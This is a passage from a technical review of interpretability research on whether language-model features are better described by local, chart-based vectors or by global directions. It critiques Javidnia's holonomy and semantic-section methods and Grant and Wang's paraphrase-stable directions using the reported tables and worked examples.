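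*Jamming* is crowding within a single chart. For this measurement, Javidnia trained a separate dictionary of 256 atoms on each of 40 charts. Jamming compares the typical number of active atoms with the number of directions that matter to the model's predictions. Too many atoms in too few dimensions have to overlap. If $k$ atoms of length 1 lie in $r$ dimensions, then

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (a_i \cdot a_j)^2 \ge \frac{k^2}{r} - k .$$

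For 40 unit-length atoms in 10 dimensions, the squared dot products over the 1,560 ordered pairs sum to at least 120, so a typical dot product is at least about 0.28 in size. A weighted version of this bound guaranteed some interference in 35 of the 40 charts in Llama, 38 in Qwen 2.5 3B and all 40 in Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary size was a choice, so this is better evidence that the atoms overlap than that the model's features do. It is also no reason to prefer local dictionaries, which would have the same problem with superposition as a global one.

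*Shearing* measures a mismatch between two linked charts. The transport $Q$ comes from the activations that the charts share. One can also ignore the activations and find the rotation $P$ that best lines up the axes of one chart with those of the other. The shearing score is

$$D_{\text{shear}} = \frac{\|Q - P\|_F}{2\sqrt{k}},$$

where $k = 32$ and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is zero when the two rotations agree. If they disagree by the same angle $\theta$ in every direction, it is $\sin(\theta/2)$.

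*Holonomy* is the change that remains after going around a closed loop of charts. For each link, Javidnia expressed the disagreement as a rotation $g = P^T Q$, then multiplied these rotations around the loop to get $h$. The score is

$$D_{\text{hol}} = \frac{\|h - I\|_F}{\sqrt{2k}},$$

where $I$ is the rotation that changes nothing. The table gives the average scores, along with the angle that would produce each score if every direction were off by the same amount.

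| Model | Shearing | Same as an angle | Holonomy | Same as an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 23° | 0.55 | 46° |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.24 | 27° | 0.69 | 58° |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 19° | 0.55 | 45° |
| Llama with random axes | 0.64 | 80° | 1.00 | 90° |

The holonomy scores provide less information beyond the shearing scores than they seem to. Four unrelated disagreements of 23 degrees would typically combine to about 44 degrees, so Llama's average holonomy score is roughly what ordinary shearing would produce around a loop of four or five charts.

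The definition is also flawed because it multiplies rotations written in different coordinates. The rotation $g$ for a link goes from chart $u$ to chart $v$ with $Q$ and back with $P^T$, so its entries refer to the axes of $u$. The rotation for the next link refers to the axes of $v$. Multiplying them without converting the coordinates makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose two charts have two axes each and both links give a turn of 20 degrees, for a total of 40. PCA leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary. Reversing one axis of the first chart changes the first link's turn to −20 degrees, and the total becomes zero, although the model is the same. Javidnia's proof that holonomy does not depend on the coordinates assumes that $g$ responds to a change of axes differently from how it does under this definition.

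### What the random axes show

The last row of the table is a control in which Javidnia kept Llama's activations, clusters and links but gave each chart 32 random perpendicular axes. Shearing tripled, and holonomy rose to the average for a completely random rotation. Javidnia concluded that the method detects structure the model has learned and doesn't give the same result with arbitrary axes.

That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't support the case against global dictionaries. The control shows that real charts fit together much better than random ones. Evidence against a global dictionary would have to show that real charts fit together worse than they would if such a dictionary existed. Researchers could test this by generating artificial activations from a single known dictionary and running the same procedure on them. The scores would probably not be zero, because each chart discards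 3,040 of the 3,072 dimensions, and what it discards can differ from chart to chart.

In Javidnia's other checks, Llama's average holonomy stayed between 0.54 and 0.58 with 64, 128 or 256 charts of 16 or 32 axes each, and it hardly changed with the random seed used for the later steps. The measurement is therefore repeatable, but these checks also can't rule out that the discarded dimensions caused the mismatch.

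### A feature as a family of vectors

In the second paper, Javidnia defined the proposed replacement for a global feature. A *semantic section* assigns a vector $s_c$ to every chart $c$ in a connected group. Only the line along which each vector points matters, so its length and sign are irrelevant. Let $T_{vu}$ be the transport from chart $u$ to chart $v$. The *edge defect* compares the vector that arrives in $v$ with the one that the section already has there:

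$$\delta_{vu} = \min_{\sigma = \pm 1} \left\| \frac{T_{vu}s_u}{\|T_{vu}s_u\|} - \sigma \frac{s_v}{\|s_v\|} \right\| .$$

If the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors is at most 90 degrees, the defect is $2\sin(\theta/2)$. The *cycle defect* makes the same comparison after carrying a vector around a loop and back to its own chart. This version applies the transports one after another, so it avoids the first paper's problem with coordinates.

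Low edge defects are weak evidence of a real feature if the charts form a tree, in which there is only one route between any two charts. One can start with any vector, even a random one, carry it along the links and assign each chart the vector that arrives there, which makes every edge defect zero. A loop is a stricter test because it provides two routes to the same chart, and the results can differ. Javidnia proved that the route makes no difference exactly when every cycle defect is zero.

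Suppose four charts, A, B, C and D, form a loop, each with two axes. The section has the vector $(1, 0)$ in every chart, and transport along each link turns vectors by 8 degrees. The vector from A arrives in B as $(0.99, 0.14)$, which is 8 degrees from B's own vector, so the edge defect is $2\sin 4° \approx 0.14$. The other three links have the same defect. Javidnia allows an average edge defect of up to 0.18, so each link looks acceptable. But the turns add up over the loop, and the vector returns to A as $(0.85, 0.53)$, a turn of 32 degrees and a cycle defect of about 0.55. This is above the limit of 0.35, so the section counts as *twisted*.

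(The actual search has a further check that this example would fail. It drops a chart if the section's vector there differs by more than 0.25 from the starting vector carried there along a single route. Starting from A, the difference at C would be 0.28.)

The only twisted section found at layer 16 of Llama also has four charts and one loop. Its average edge defect is 0.12, and its cycle defect is 0.375, a turn of about 22 degrees. A vector carried around the loop therefore returns with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the original. In most of the retraining studies, two atoms with a similarity of 0.7 would count as the same. By that standard, a researcher could keep the same name all the way around the loop.

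A loop can also turn a vector even if every feature has one global direction. Three planes in three-dimensional space, with perpendiculars 60 degrees apart, give an example. Tilting one plane about the line where it meets the next, until the two coincide, carries an arrow from the first to the second. After three such steps, the arrow is back in its original plane but has turned by about 32 degrees. The turn comes from forcing each plane onto the next, and a feature can still keep one fixed direction in the three-dimensional space. Transports between 32-dimensional charts can have the same effect, so a twisted section doesn't rule out a global feature.

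### What the search found

Javidnia searched for sections using all 32 axes from each of 16 charts as starting vectors, or 512 per model. The search carried each vector outward through the links, averaged the results where several routes met, and removed charts and links with large defects. It then merged similar results and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Main requirements | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
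|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalizable | 6 or more charts, a loop, average cycle defect up to 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Twisted | 4 or more charts, a loop, average cycle defect of at least 0.35 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tree-local | 4 or more charts, no loop | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Fragile | Everything else | 32 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | | 36 | 24 | 66 |

Of the 126 candidates, 88 were fragile, covering only about two charts on average. A fragile candidate may be a local feature, or the links around it may be too poor to follow it further. Only 16 of the 126 were globalizable, 14 of them in Gemma. The largest of these covered 23 charts and nine loops with an average cycle defect of 0.22, or a turn of about 13 degrees. Consistency around loops is a far stricter test than agreement along a tree, so this result suggests that some directions in Gemma can be followed quite consistently through many clusters.

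The evidence that this result generalizes is limited, even though it comes from three models. Llama and Qwen had one globalizable section each, and neither remained globalizable under every reasonable change to the thresholds. At layer 20 of Llama, the search found no globalizable or twisted sections. The evidence for obstructed meanings consists of seven twisted sections across the three models, with no random control to estimate how many the search would find by chance.

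The totals also don't count separate features. In Qwen, the search merged the results from 192 starting vectors into one tree-local section. Six of that section's 15 charts were among the 16 starting charts, and those six have 32 axes each, or 192 in total. The search therefore merged every axis of those six charts into one section, even though the axes within a chart are perpendicular. It did so because the merging rule compares the type of section, the charts it covers and its average scores, but not the directions of its vectors. Llama's twisted section likewise combines three perpendicular axes of one chart. Because a section can combine perpendicular vectors from the same chart, it can't yet serve as a unit with one name.

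### Do low cosines rule out a global vector?

Javidnia argues against global vectors mainly by comparing two rules for recognising a feature in different charts. The section rule matches two vectors if they belong to the same section, and the cosine rule matches them if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. Gemma's 14 globalizable sections contained 1,221 pairs of vectors. The section rule recovered all of these pairs, while the cosine rule recovered 19.57% at a threshold of 0.3, 2.62% at 0.5 and none at 0.7.

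The section rule's score is perfect "by construction", as Javidnia acknowledges. Two vectors counted as a correct match if they belonged to the same section, and the rule matches vectors by the same test, so the score is not an empirical result. A fair comparison would need independent evidence that two vectors mean the same thing, such as labels from people who had read the text that activates them.

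The low cosines might still count against global vectors, but that depends on which coordinates were used to compare the vectors. The paper defines each vector by its coordinates in its own chart and doesn't mention converting them to the model's coordinates before the comparison. Without that conversion, even a single global vector could have a low cosine similarity with itself across charts. For example, if two charts cover the same plane but their axes are rotated by 90 degrees, the same vector could be $(1, 0)$ in one and $(0, 1)$ in the other, which gives a cosine similarity of zero.

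The reported figures look much like what one would get without the conversion. Javidnia calls the cosines "signed", but every reported minimum is positive, even for a section with 253 pairs, so they appear to be absolute values. Two unrelated lists of 32 numbers have an average absolute cosine of 0.14. The two twisted sections in Gemma that the paper examines closely both averaged 0.16. About 9% of unrelated pairs would pass the threshold of 0.3, compared with 14% of the pairs in Gemma's twisted sections. The low cosines are therefore weak evidence about directions in the model, though this comparison doesn't settle which coordinates the calculation used.

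Converting the vectors would not fully solve the problem, because each chart can represent only the part of a global vector that lies along its 32 axes. Suppose a feature points along $(1, 1, 1)$, one chart keeps the first two coordinates, and another keeps the first and third. The feature's projections are then $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, whose cosine similarity is only 0.5. A useful check would be to project SAE atoms with well-tested names onto each chart and compare the projections in the same way. If atoms that work well across contexts also had low cosines, a low cosine could not show that a feature needs separate local vectors.

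### Would anyone name these vectors?

Javidnia doesn't name any of the "semantic" sections, show the text that activates them or test their effect on the model's output, and so doesn't show that they have meanings. Their coherence is entirely geometric. A direction could pass through many charts consistently because it represents French, or because it tracks a token's position in the text.

The choice of starting vectors makes clear names less likely. A chart's axes must be perpendicular, unlike features in superposition, so one axis can easily mix several features. PCA directions did worse than SAE latents in Cunningham and colleagues' naming tests. PCA directions might do better on a narrow range of text, as the 2022 toy models suggested, but Javidnia's results on jamming imply that the charts are still crowded.

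An SAE latent for French, for example, would be a better starting vector. One could find its direction in one chart and carry it to others. If the resulting section predicted French text in a chart where the original latent failed, local naming would have a clear advantage. The conversations in which a direction for true answers flipped on some topics would also be a good test, because a global name failed there and a local one might work.

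### What paraphrases have in common

Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, used independent evidence that two activations should mean the same thing. They compared paraphrases, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower". They averaged the activations over each sentence, reduced them to 128 dimensions and took the difference $\Delta_i$ between the two versions of sentence $i$. They then computed

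$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i \Delta_i^T .$$

For a direction $w$ of length 1, $w^T L w$ is the average squared change along $w$ when someone rephrases a sentence. The researchers kept the 20 perpendicular directions with the smallest change.

A direction can be stable simply because it never varies, so Grant and Wang also tested whether the 20 directions could tell facts apart. They learned the directions from 350 of 500 facts. On the other 150, they tried to match sentences to the right fact among others with the same relation, so confusing Paris and France with Berlin and Germany would count as an error. The table gives the average accuracy across eight models.

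| Directions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 most stable under paraphrase | 81.6% |
| Full activation vector | 64.5% |
| 20 random directions | 51.2% |
| 20 directions with the most variance (PCA) | 30.5% |

One set of 20 directions therefore worked for many facts and wordings, including facts that weren't used to choose it. This is good evidence that some content has shared coordinates, and it fits with Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's case for shared atoms. But it doesn't provide 20 named features, because any rotation of the 20 axes would describe the same space, and nobody has shown that the individual axes have meanings. Paraphrases also usually share a topic and style, so the result is weak evidence about whether a feature is the same in contracts and in football chats.

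The poor result for PCA suggests a possible weakness in Javidnia's method. The directions with the most variance were worse than random ones at identifying a fact, and each chart keeps directions of that kind. The charts may therefore discard some of the content that different contexts share. Grant and Wang used whole sentences and applied PCA to all of them together, so someone would have to repeat the comparison within Javidnia's charts to find out.

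Models still rely on context-dependent directions. When Grant and Wang removed the directions that changed most between paraphrases, the models' recall of facts fell to between 0 and 5%. So a list of stable directions would leave out much of what a model uses to produce its answers, even if it were enough to identify the fact in a sentence.

### Loops made of paraphrases

Grant and Wang also tested for holonomy. For each of 60 facts, they connected five paraphrases in a ring. They added six larger rings, each joining ten facts that share a relation, such as countries and their capitals. Each sentence had its own local axes, and rotations linked neighbouring sentences. If local meanings twist around a loop, real paraphrases should give different results from a control with shuffled paraphrases.

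They found holonomy between 2.5 and 3.1, on a scale where random rotations give about 4. This was not significantly above the shuffled control in any model ($p$ = 0.10–0.33). Divided by 4 to match Javidnia's scale, these figures are 0.63 to 0.78, higher than the average of 0.55 for Llama. A large holonomy score can therefore be indistinguishable from a suitable control, and Javidnia's control doesn't address this possibility.

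This doesn't refute Javidnia's measurements, because the two graphs represent different things. In Javidnia's graph, each point is a cluster of token activations, and a link means that two clusters are close together in activation space. In Grant and Wang's graph, each point is a sentence, and a link within a fact's ring means that two sentences express the same fact. Javidnia's graph covers a wider variety of text, but there is no independent evidence that anything keeps its meaning along a link. Grant and Wang's graph provides that evidence within each fact, but only for a narrow range of contexts. A non-significant result could also mean that the test was too weak to detect a real effect.

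Grant and Wang got a more positive result from loops that connect different layers of a model. They measured whether moving to the next layer and switching to a paraphrase give the same result in either order. Across six models, those with less disagreement between the two orders tended to keep more facts correct when the researchers pushed the models' activations in a random direction (rank correlation 0.90). However, the ranking used only two layers. With 16 layers, Qwen 2.5 7B had the most disagreement of the five models measured, yet it was one of the three that kept the most facts. The measure concerns consistency between layers, so it can't show that a feature needs different vectors in different kinds of text.

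Researchers could combine the two methods by choosing paraphrases whose activations fall in different charts. If Javidnia's transports are right, they should predict one activation from the other better than a single linear map fitted to all charts, including on pairs not used to fit either. The single map would need as many parameters as the transports, or the local method could predict better just because it is more flexible.
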